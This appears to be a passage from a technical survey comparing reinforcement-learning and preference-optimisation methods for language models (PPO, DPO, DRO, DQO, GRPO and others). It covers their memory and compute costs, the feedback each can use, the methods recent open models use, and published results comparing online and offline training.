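It's unclear whether one network can both produce good text and estimate values accurately. Richemond and colleagues found that DRO did much worse when the policy and value function shared a network. Their shared network had a separate output for the value, which ShiQ doesn't have, so the result may not apply to ShiQ. But ShiQ also uses the same parameters for both tasks, so an update that corrects a value can disturb the token probabilities. ShiQ's proof doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that the model can represent any set of logits and that the stored responses cover everything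 the reference model might write.

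## What each method costs in memory and computing time

Ji and colleagues say that PPO requires extra models and constant sampling. The extra models mainly take memory, and the sampling mainly takes time. DQO avoids sampling during training but still needs nearly all of the extra memory. GRPO roughly reverses this, using less memory but still sampling during training.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

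Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common setup uses the Adam optimiser in mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic with two-byte numbers but keeps a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the working weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the more precise copy, and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam maintains. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. A frozen model of the same size needs only the two-byte weights, which take 14 GB.

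The figures in the table are for networks that each have 7 billion parameters and stay in GPU memory. They exclude activations, which are the intermediate results needed to compute gradients, and the caches that models use while generating text.

| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
| DRO, DQO, OREO | Policy, value network | Reference model | 238 GB |
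| GRPO with a learned reward | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO, ShiQ | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |

Memory use depends mainly on the number of trained networks. Removing PPO's value network saves 112 GB, compared with 14 GB for its reward model. DRO, DQO and OREO drop the reward model but keep the value network, so they still need 238 GB, or 94 per cent as much memory as PPO. PPO also needs 238 GB if a program checks the answers, because it then doesn't need a reward model. GRPO, which is online, needs 98 GB less than DQO. Going offline therefore mainly saves sampling during training, and does not remove the value network.

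Online methods need extra memory while they generate. A model caches intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't recompute them for the next one. In a 7-billion-parameter model with Llama 2's design, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, which comes to 8.4 GB for a response of 16,000 tokens and 268 GB for 32 such responses. Many newer designs have much smaller caches. A training system can make room by moving other data out of GPU memory, or it can generate on separate GPUs, which then need their own 14 GB copy of the policy. Anyone who samples an offline dataset also needs these caches, but only before training, when the GPUs hold nothing else.

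### Ways to use less memory

For 7-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues trained OREO's value network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save computation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. At the rank they used, 64, the pair for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 3 per cent as many parameters as the matrix itself. If that ratio held throughout the network, the value network would take about 17 GB instead of 112, and OREO's total would fall from 238 GB to about 143. Using LoRA for PPO's value network would likewise reduce PPO's total from 252 GB to about 157. The value network can also be smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, and its value network had 6 billion.

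Some methods avoid the value network by sampling more responses. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, introduced a method called OAPL that uses essentially the same squared error as DRO but estimates V from a group of responses to the same prompt:

V ≈ β ln(average of exp(r/β) over the group).

If β is 1 and two of eight responses earn a reward of 1, the estimate is 0.357. OAPL also measures how far the policy has moved from the model that generated the responses, rather than from the original reference model. The generating model's log-probabilities come with the responses, so training needs only the 112 GB for the policy. Like GRPO, OAPL requires several sampled responses per prompt, while DRO can work with one.

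Offline methods can also avoid keeping the 14 GB reference model in memory during training. The responses never change, so engineers can run the reference model over them once and store the results. DPO and DRO need one number per response. DQO needs one per token, and ShiQ needs two, because it also uses the overall level of the reference model's logits. If Ji and colleagues' 150,000 responses for MATH averaged 300 tokens, DQO's stored numbers would take about 180 MB. OREO's extra KL penalty compares the trained and reference models' probabilities for every possible next token, so one stored number per token isn't enough to compute it exactly. PPO can't compute these numbers before training, because it generates its responses during training.

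The choice of optimiser also affects memory use. Richemond and colleagues trained DRO with AdaFactor, which replaces one of Adam's running averages with a compact summary and can omit the other. In the mixed-precision setup above, doing both would reduce the memory for a trained network from 16 bytes per parameter to about 8, or from 112 GB to 56 GB. This change can save more memory than switching from PPO to DQO, so a comparison of two methods is fair only if both use the same memory-saving techniques.

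### Time spent generating responses

Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time, and each new token requires reading all the weights from memory. The A100 GPUs that Ji and colleagues used can each read about 2,000 GB per second. A 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 therefore needs at least 7 milliseconds per token, or nearly two minutes for a response of 16,000 tokens. The GPU can work on many responses at once, but it still has to generate the tokens of each response in order. In a training update, all the tokens already exist, so the model can process them together.

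Researchers have measured very different shares of training time for generation:

- *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91 per cent for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model when responses could have up to 16,000 tokens. At limits of 32,000 or more, the share exceeded 95 per cent.
- Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, give a range of 50 to 80 per cent.
- *ReFlow* (2026) gives a figure of around 80 per cent.
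- Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements from 70 to over 90 per cent, but measured only 49 per cent on a production workload and 58 per cent on a version with longer reasoning.

Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower figures to shorter responses. Generation would probably take a smaller share of training time for a model that writes short emails or summaries than for one that solves competition problems.

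The larger the share of each training step spent generating text, the more time a method can save by not generating. If generation takes half of each step, removing it makes training at most twice as fast. If it takes 80 per cent, training becomes at most 5 times as fast, and if it takes 95 per cent, at most 20 times.

Dropping the critic saves little time when responses are long, because generation takes up most of each step. Suppose generation takes 80 per cent of a PPO step and the policy and critic split the rest equally. GRPO, which has no critic, would then shorten each step by only about 10 per cent with the same number of responses, even though it needs 112 GB less memory.

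### Recovering idle time with asynchronous sampling

Much of the generation time is spent waiting, because in synchronous training an update can't start until the longest response in the batch is complete. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1 per cent of responses were more than ten times as long as the median. *History Rhymes* examines a step in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase. *Part II* (2025), a paper about a training system called ROLL Flash, notes that adding GPUs speeds up the updates but only slightly reduces the delay from very long responses.

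Asynchronous systems keep generating responses while the policy updates. DORA, which Hu and colleagues built at Meituan, keeps several versions of the policy running at once. A long response continues on the version that started it, while new prompts go to the latest version. The trainer starts an update as soon as enough responses are ready, and a limit on the number of versions keeps the data from getting too old.

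The table below gives the gains of two asynchronous training systems, LlamaRL and AReaL, over synchronous training. The LlamaRL figures come from *LlamaRL* (2025), and the AReaL figure comes from Gholipour and colleagues' survey.

| System | Model size | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 1.5 to 32 billion | 2.77 times the throughput |
| LlamaRL | 8 billion | 2.52 times faster per step |
| LlamaRL | 70 billion | 3.98 times faster per step |
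| LlamaRL | 405 billion | 10.7 times faster per step |
| DORA | 32 billion | Up to 2.12 times the throughput |
| DORA, in production | About 500 billion | Generation 3.6 to 6.2 times faster |

These figures depend on the baseline. DORA had 2.12 times the throughput of Meituan's own synchronous system and 2.6 times that of the open-source framework Slime running in synchronous mode. The production figures cover generation only, so whole training steps sped up by less. The largest production gain, 6.2 times, was on agent tasks, where response lengths vary most.

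The usual drawback of asynchronous training is that some responses come from an older policy. In a 100-step test by Hu and colleagues, DORA's rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training, but two other asynchronous schemes ended with lower ones. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids old data by overlapping generation and training within each iteration. The trainer processes each response as soon as it is complete, and all the responses in an iteration come from the same policy. If generation takes 60 seconds and training takes 40, overlapping them cuts the iteration from 100 seconds to about 60. Overlap alone can at most double the speed, but the method also avoids waiting for the slowest response in each generation batch, and in practice it can more than double the speed.

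Other systems speed up training while keeping it synchronous. Ji and colleagues built their implementation of DQO on HybridFlow, one of an earlier group of systems that, according to Hu and colleagues, mainly improved how models share hardware. RollPacker, which schedules responses by predicted length, made synchronous training 2.03 to 2.56 times faster, according to figures collected by Gholipour and colleagues.

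None of these systems reduces the number of responses that training needs, but some newer methods do. GRESO uses past rewards to skip prompts that are likely to teach the model nothing, such as problems it always solves, and it needed 3.35 times fewer responses. The gains from combining methods don't simply multiply, because two methods may remove the same waste. But engineers have more ways to reduce PPO's computation now than when Ji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues called it computationally demanding in 2024, so offline methods have a smaller advantage over it.

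### The cost of an offline dataset

Offline training also starts with generating responses, unless suitable data already exist. Ji and colleagues sampled 20 responses per problem, or 150,000 for MATH alone. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues sampled 10 responses to each problem in GSM8K and MATH, or about 150,000 in total. For their 7-billion-parameter model, they sampled 16 per problem, or about 240,000, and kept at most eight. GRPO with groups of 16 generates 120,000 responses in one pass through MATH. These offline methods therefore sample about as many responses as an online method would in one or two passes over the same problems.

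Process scores take even more computation. To find where a failed response went wrong, Ji and colleagues cut it off at successively earlier points and sampled 20 completions from each until at least one of the 20 was correct. With the Gemma model, about 122,000 of the 150,000 MATH responses were wrong. Cutting each failed response just once would require about 2.4 million completions, although those that start near the end of a solution are short.

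Ji and colleagues also reported approximate training times on eight A100s, not counting the time spent sampling:

| Method | Qwen2 and Gemma | Qwen2.5 with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| DPO and KTO | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| DRO | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| DQO | 8 hours | 12 hours |

DQO took twice as long as DPO on the first two models. However, DPO made one pass over its data, while DRO and DQO made up to five, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the value network. Rejection sampling was quick partly because it trained only on correct responses.

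### When reusing responses pays off

Suppose that sampling a dataset takes 4 hours and one training pass takes 1 hour, so generation accounts for 80 per cent of the total. With one pass, an offline run and a synchronous online run with the same number of responses both take 5 hours, so storing the responses saves no time. Each further offline pass reuses the stored responses and takes 1 hour, while an online pass with fresh responses takes 5. Two passes therefore take 6 hours offline and 10 hours online, and ten passes take 14 hours offline and 50 hours online.

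This calculation makes offline training look more efficient than it is if the model learns less from later passes over the same responses than it would from new responses. Ji and colleagues' choices suggest that it does, since each run got little benefit from reuse. They allowed up to five passes but chose the version of DRO from after the first. For DQO, they chose the version from after the second pass on Qwen2 and Gemma, and from after the first on the long-reasoning model.

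Reusing responses saves much more time across separate runs. Ji and colleagues tried five values of β, three learning rates for the policy and two for the value network. Testing every combination would take 30 runs, all of which could use the same responses. In the example above, 30 one-pass runs would take 34 hours offline and 150 online. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* calls this approach "infer once, train many". It helps most when researchers need to compare several losses or settings, and much less when a team already knows its settings and trains one model.

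The other clear case for offline training is when the data already exist. Richemond and colleagues trained DRO on UltraFeedback, which contained scored responses, so they didn't need to sample any. Training their 3-billion-parameter model still took about two days on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

Developers can also sample new responses only occasionally. Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model in two rounds. They sampled eight responses to each training prompt, dropped the prompts with no correct response and trained for one pass. They then used the updated model to sample responses to 4,000 of the prompts and trained for four more passes. They used about 200,000 responses in total. DeepCoder, which started from the same model and trained with a version of GRPO, used about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early responses count as half. OAPL matched or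 slightly beat DeepCoder on a coding benchmark, although Ritter and colleagues couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's full published score.

That comparison counts responses, and a method can use fewer responses but more training passes. Gholipour and colleagues recommend instead measuring the GPU-hours needed to reach a given level of quality. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compared had reported gains in both speed and how much the model learned from its responses. The original DQO and OREO experiments show that offline training can improve a model without sampling during training, but not that it reaches the same quality as PPO with less computation, because neither included PPO as a baseline.

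## What kinds of feedback each method can learn from

Which methods suit a developer depends partly on the feedback it can collect. A company with millions of users, a laboratory with paid annotators and a team with a set of solved problems can each collect different kinds. Comparing methods by GPU-hours leaves out the cost of judging responses.

### Pairs, ratings, checks and step scores

| Feedback | Usual source | Cost | Main source of error |
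|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Paid annotators or an AI judge | High for people, low for a model | Verdicts on similar responses are close to random |
| Thumbs up or down | Users | Very low | Users have different standards |
| Numerical scores | A reward model or an AI judge | Low | The policy can exploit the judge's mistakes |
| Checked answers | A program | Low if answers or tests exist | Bad reasoning can reach a right answer, and tests can be wrong |
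| Step scores | Experts, or many extra samples | High | A sound step can look faulty if the model rarely finishes the solution |

Ji and colleagues classify methods by the feedback they can use. Rejection sampling learns only from successful responses. DPO also learns from failed responses, but only if they can be paired with a successful response to the same prompt. KTO and DRO don't need such pairs, and PPO and DQO can also use scores for individual steps of a response.

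Engineers can convert one kind of feedback into another, so these limits are not strict. A reward model trained on pairs produces scores for DRO or DQO, and two scored responses to the same prompt make a pair for DPO. The second conversion loses information, since scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same pair as scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues consider this a growing problem for methods that fit only differences in reward, because newer reward models and answer checks both give absolute scores. Engineers who wanted to use those scores fully had to turn to more complex online methods such as PPO.

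Feedback from checked answers also contains errors. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For several sets of programming problems, they had a model write both a solution and the tests. They kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80 per cent of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. If the solution was slightly wrong, this could delete the tests that would have caught the mistake.

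Step scores are the hardest to get. Ji and colleagues split each failed response into n segments and found the last point from which at least one of 20 new completions succeeded. Each segment before that point got a reward of 1/n, so a five-segment response that was last recoverable after the third segment would get 0.6 in total. This method can make a sound opening look faulty. If the model completes the opening correctly only 5 per cent of the time, all 20 completions will fail 36 per cent of the time. The method can also reward a faulty segment if one completion recovers from the error or guesses the answer.

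### The case for single ratings

Richemond and colleagues designed DRO on the premise that ratings of single responses are far more plentiful than pairwise comparisons. Users can click thumbs up or down while they use a chatbot, whereas comparing two responses is usually paid work. Richemond and colleagues suggest that user feedback could supply orders of magnitude more data, though they don't measure this. The premise is reasonable for a company with a popular product but less useful to a team without users. AI judges have also made pairwise comparisons much cheaper.

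Richemond and colleagues also argue that comparisons get harder as models improve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose score is higher by 0.2 wins only 55 per cent of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which response is better. But thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can be even less informative when responses are this close, because both get a thumbs up if users are happy with both.

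A more serious objection is that ratings from different prompts and users are hard to compare. A response that gets a thumbs down on a difficult legal question may be better than one that gets a thumbs up for suggesting a synonym. DRO's V(x) corrects for differences between prompts but not between users.

When one person compares two responses, their general strictness affects both and cancels out, but it doesn't cancel when two people rate one response each. If ratings contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and users' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two ratings has a variance of 2 when they come from the same user and 10 when they come from different users. An engineer would then need five times as many ratings for the same precision, which is worthwhile if ratings are 100 times more plentiful than comparisons.

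More data does not correct a systematic bias. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on a million of their ratings will learn to flatter more reliably than one trained on a thousand. Paid annotators can have the same bias, but a company can give them instructions and check their work.

The DRO experiments leave these questions open. They used UltraFeedback, in which a single AI judge, GPT-4, scored every response. Richemond and colleagues rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset, and they acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models. Their results show that DRO can learn from single scores, but not how well it learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by thousands of different users.

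### Twenty attempts, three of them correct

Suppose that 3 of the 20 solutions that Ji and colleagues sampled for a problem are correct. Rejection sampling keeps only those 3. DPO can pair each correct solution with each of the 17 wrong ones, which gives 51 pairs. DRO and DQO use all 20 solutions, with a reward of 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each wrong one.

The 51 pairs contain much less information than 51 separate comparisons because they come from only 20 verdicts. Each correct solution appears in 17 of the pairs, so if one correct solution reached its answer by luck, a third of the pairs would train the model to prefer bad reasoning.

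The methods are also more alike than you would expect from their datasets. The table shows how strongly each one raises or lowers a solution's log-probability in the first update, when the policy still equals the reference model. For DRO, V is the average reward, 0.15.

| Method | Each correct solution | Each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | +1 | 0 |
| DPO, all 51 pairs | +8.5 | −1.5 |
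| GRPO | +2.38 | −0.42 |
| DRO | +0.85 | −0.15 |

The size of these numbers matters little, because the learning rate can compensate for it. The ratio between the columns is about 5.7 to 1 for DPO, GRPO and DRO, so all three start by moving the policy in the same direction on this problem. Their updates diverge later, as DRO's errors shrink towards zero and DPO keeps widening the gaps. DQO at λ = 1 starts with DRO's numbers for the first token, then uses its own value estimate at each later position.

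So DPO can use all 17 failures, even though the set is unbalanced. Ji and colleagues' other concern, that pairs for mathematics are hard to obtain without expert annotators, also matters less when a program can check the answers. About 3.8 of every 20 solutions that the Gemma model generated for MATH problems were correct. They drew 93,314 pairs from these solutions for their own DPO baseline, so that it trained on at least as many responses as DQO, counting repeats.

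### When all twenty attempts fail

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 20 attempts will all fail about 82 per cent of the time. When that happens, rejection sampling has no solutions to train on, DPO has no correct solution to pair with an incorrect one, and GRPO gets no training signal.

What DRO learns depends on V. If V is also zero for this problem, the reference policy already has zero error and nothing changes. The same would be true of a dataset containing only failures. But in a mixed dataset, the value network may predict V = 0.15 because similar problems have some correct solutions. DRO then treats all 20 solutions as worse than expected. With β = 0.03, as Ji and colleagues used, the target log-ratio is −0.15/0.03 = −5, which would make each solution about 148 times less likely than under the reference policy.

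The probability removed from the 20 failures may shift to a correct method or to another wrong one, and the failures give no information about which. Learning from them can still help if they share an error, such as dropping minus signs, that is rare in successful solutions to other problems. But DPO could learn to avoid the same error from problems with both successful and failed solutions, so the extra benefit may be small.

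The other methods differ mainly in how they judge a failure:

- KTO lowers the probability of a failed solution without estimating how hard the problem was.
- DQO at λ = 1 lowers a token's probability most where its value network had expected success, which can include sound tokens written just before the mistake.
- PPO's critic can also mark all 20 solutions as disappointing, but PPO then samples again and finds out whether the new solutions are any better.

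Extra sampling can also help offline methods. When Ji and colleagues cut a failed solution short and completed it 20 times, each successful completion produced a full correct solution that could be used as training data for rejection sampling or as half of a preference pair for DPO.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates how often groups give no signal in online training, using 6,000 problems and eight attempts at each. The share of these groups rose towards 100% during training, because all eight attempts succeeded on more and more problems. DAPO, which replaces these groups, learned fastest but had to sample 3.5 times as much.

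The simulation also gives a reason to keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO removes. The division gives more weight to problems where nearly all attempts have the same result, such as one success in eight attempts. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Unlike in a real model, practice on one simulated problem couldn't help with another, because each had its own success probability.

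### When a separate reward model needs fewer comparisons

A team with preference pairs can train a policy on them directly with DPO, or train a reward model first and then optimise the policy against it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a reward model first can require fewer pairs, because a reward is sometimes much simpler than the policy that maximises it.

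The three-response example has this property. Its reward is 1 for A's ending and 0 for every other token, but the optimal policy changes the probabilities of all four tokens, by amounts that also depend on how likely the reference model was to finish with A. A reward model has to learn only the simple reward rule, while DPO has to learn the resulting change in each token's probability.

Shi and colleagues' proof concerns responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, and the reward for the second is already known. Both models can represent the correct solution. With n pairs, and ignoring constants, the average squared error in the reward differences is

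- k ln d / n for the reward model;
- at least d / n for DPO, once n is about d² or more.

With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, and a million pairs, the error is about 0.00035 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO. Both errors are inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so the reward model needs roughly a third as many to reach the same error. Assuming that 5 per cent of features matter is realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite a measurement of 4.2 to 7.5 per cent for a reward model trained on top of frozen features.

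However, the conditions are narrow. The reward model gets this error only if its training searches for the best rule with at most k features, which is impractical when d is large. A practical alternative has a proven bound of √(k ln d / n), or 0.019 in the same example. This is worse than DPO's 0.001, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical version. The proof also doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens. In a simpler model, where features describe the whole response, both approaches need the same number of pairs.

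Shi and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to ordinary training. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, either as a reward model or with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward at judging which response was better and which was safer. This supports the general idea, but the models were small and the test compared rewards rather than the policies they would produce.

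With unlimited data, whether DPO or training with a reward model works better depends on which network is too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum, using a reward model is at least as good as DPO. Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, which uses a single-parameter policy, is one such case. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO is at least as good because it doesn't rely on an inaccurate reward model. Shi and colleagues found both patterns when they froze parts of their GPT-2 models. If both networks are too limited, either approach can do better.

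### What recent open models use

Recent technical reports show how developers match methods to feedback in practice. The table covers Olmo 3, models from Mistral (*Ministral 3* (2026)), DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-V4* (2026)) and JetBrains (*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026)), and a Swiss open model (*Apertus* (2025)).

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Supervised fine-tuning; DPO on stored pairs; a GRPO variant with answer checks and an AI judge |
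| Ministral 3 Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning; online DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | Supervised fine-tuning; GRPO with checked answers; GRPO with rubric scores; online DPO |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO; distillation into one model |
| Mellum 2 | Supervised fine-tuning; a GRPO variant with checked answers |
| Apertus | Supervised fine-tuning; QRPO with scores from a reward model and an AI judge |

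Four of the five developers use GRPO or a variant to train on checked answers. Mellum 2's developers chose checks over human feedback because every training prompt had a clear test of correctness, so a learned reward model would only have added noise.

DPO is used for different purposes in different training recipes. Olmo 3's developers used it to improve reasoning before reinforcement learning, with preference pairs that required no human judgement. For each prompt, they took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, without checking which response was better.

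The 7-billion-parameter model learned something from these pairs that it couldn't learn by imitating the preferred responses. Further supervised training on those responses lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO raised it to 72.9. Under DPO, the score fell most on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2. The two Qwen models were also closest on this benchmark, at 87.4 and 62.3, so many of the pairs probably contained little useful contrast for this skill.

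Ettinger and colleagues also tested the stages separately, with one run each:

| Training | Average score | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| With both | 74.1 | 82.3 |

DPO lowered the model's score on IFEval, but reinforcement learning that rewarded responses when checks showed they followed the instructions more than made up for the drop. Training on those checks alone lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Mixing in other tasks, including open-ended chat scored by an AI judge, prevented this.

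Mistral uses DPO as the last training stage, to suit users' preferences and improve the model's conversation. The policy writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. Training uses this probability instead of labelling one response the winner. If the probability is 70 per cent, for example, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a wider gap increases it. If a response repeats itself endlessly, it automatically loses.

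DeepSeek-V4's pipeline has no DPO stage, even for tasks that a program can't check. The policy judges responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it as both writer and judge. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The risk is that the policy may fail to detect the faults it tends to produce.

Apertus comes closest to DRO's approach. Its developers chose QRPO because it learns from absolute scores and can work offline. They used a reward model for general preferences and an AI judge for a set of constitutional values. None of the five developers used DRO or an offline Q-learning method.

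## Whether training needs fresh responses from the current model

Most of these developers have the policy write new responses during training, even though generation takes up much of the training time. They do this mainly because a stored dataset may not cover what the policy writes as training changes it. Defenders of offline training reply that the policy doesn't change much. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* argues that reinforcement learning usually starts from a strong model and adjusts only a small fraction of its parameters, so stored responses stay close to what the policy would write.

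Sampling new responses during training doesn't necessarily add new human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, point out that standard RLHF trains the reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO would use, so it isn't obvious that online training should do better. Sampling does allow the reward model and the KL penalty to be applied to the policy's current responses.

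Responses can also be stale to different degrees. Asynchronous training uses responses that may be only a few updates old, and iterated DPO falls between asynchronous and purely offline training. A method that fails with a single stored set of responses may still work well with slightly old ones.

### A response that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues use a small example to show how stored comparisons can leave a policy unconstrained. A prompt has three possible responses, X, Y and Z. The reference model never produces Z, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which X beats Y.

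| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the preferred response X probability a and the rejected response Y probability b, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β). This falls to its minimum of zero when b is zero, for any positive a. A policy that writes a third response, Z, nine times out of ten and X otherwise therefore has the same loss as one that always writes X, even though nobody has compared Z with anything.

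PPO can't end up with that policy. It computes the KL penalty on responses it samples, and that penalty is infinite for a response the reference model never writes, such as Z. DPO computes its log-ratios only on stored responses, which don't include Z. In this example, fresh sampling helps through the penalty rather than the reward, so nobody needs to judge Z.

The example is extreme because a real language model assigns some probability to almost every response. If the reference model gave Z a probability of 0.01, the penalty would be finite, and PPO could also favour Z if the reward model overrated it. The experiments on likelihood displacement are better evidence that real training can move probability to responses outside the data.

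### The 2024 tests of PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real models. Their safety experiments used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 expert comparisons. The model had learned to follow instructions from another dataset, Alpaca, so its responses were unlike those in SafeRLHF. In some runs, Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses to narrow this difference.

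Iterated DPO started from that second model. In each round, a learned reward model labelled the new responses, and the previous round's policy was the reference model. Separate evaluation models scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to a published model.

| Method | Fine-tuning beforehand | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
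| DPO | Alpaca, then safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | Alpaca, then safe responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Alpaca, then safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Bringing the model closer to the data helped DPO, and training on new responses from the current model helped more. Two rounds of this iterated DPO raised the safety rate to 99.7 per cent. But iterated DPO never caught up in helpfulness, so either generating new responses once per round wasn't often enough, or something other than freshness limited its helpfulness.

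The gaps were smaller in ordinary dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, it preferred PPO's response in 36 per cent and iterated DPO's in 28 per cent.

The largest differences were on programming. For CodeContests, a set of competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The researchers ran these on the public tests and submitted 10 to the hidden tests. For APPS, the table shows the share of introductory problems that a model solved within five attempts. All the models are versions of Code Llama.

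| Method | CodeContests, 34B | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
| DPO | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Iterated DPO | 3.2% | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% |

PPO's score of 22.4 per cent was a record at the time, above the 16.4 per cent scored by DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, PPO did not beat supervised fine-tuning at any of the three difficulty levels of APPS. This may be because a small model rarely writes a correct program for PPO to reinforce.

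These results don't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the methods differed in both their losses and the sources of their data. On CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, while PPO trained on programs the policy wrote itself. For iterated DPO on APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem. If all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. On those pairs, DPO could reduce its loss just by learning to tell the dataset's style from the model's.

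DPO's score of zero is also strange. After one pass over the data, the model often wrote meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that training broke down. The score is therefore weak evidence about what a model can learn from stored programs.

### How much PPO's settings mattered

The same paper tests three changes to PPO, added one after another. The starting version used batches of 64 responses. The last change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen. The CodeContests column gives the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,000 attempts.

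| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Every version of PPO trained on fresh responses, yet the basic version lost more than half of the model's ability on introductory APPS problems. The settings changed PPO's score by 26 points, more than the best version's 10-point lead over iterated DPO. Fresh data alone is not enough for good results on these tasks. In dialogue, the settings hardly mattered, and even basic PPO achieved most of the gain.

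The moving reference model also changes the objective. The new objective penalises rapid changes to the policy but allows it to drift far from its starting point over time, so PPO's best results did not come from the fixed-reference problem that DPO solves.

### The same comparisons for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one of these differences by giving both methods the same preference pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs and had the policy respond to prompts from the same dataset. Both methods started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores across tests of six kinds of skill.

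| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its scores were 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

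The choice of data made a much larger difference than switching from DPO to PPO. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before training. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, did as well as HH-RLHF, with about 159,000. UltraFeedback comes with an overall score for each response and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as switching to PPO did on average.

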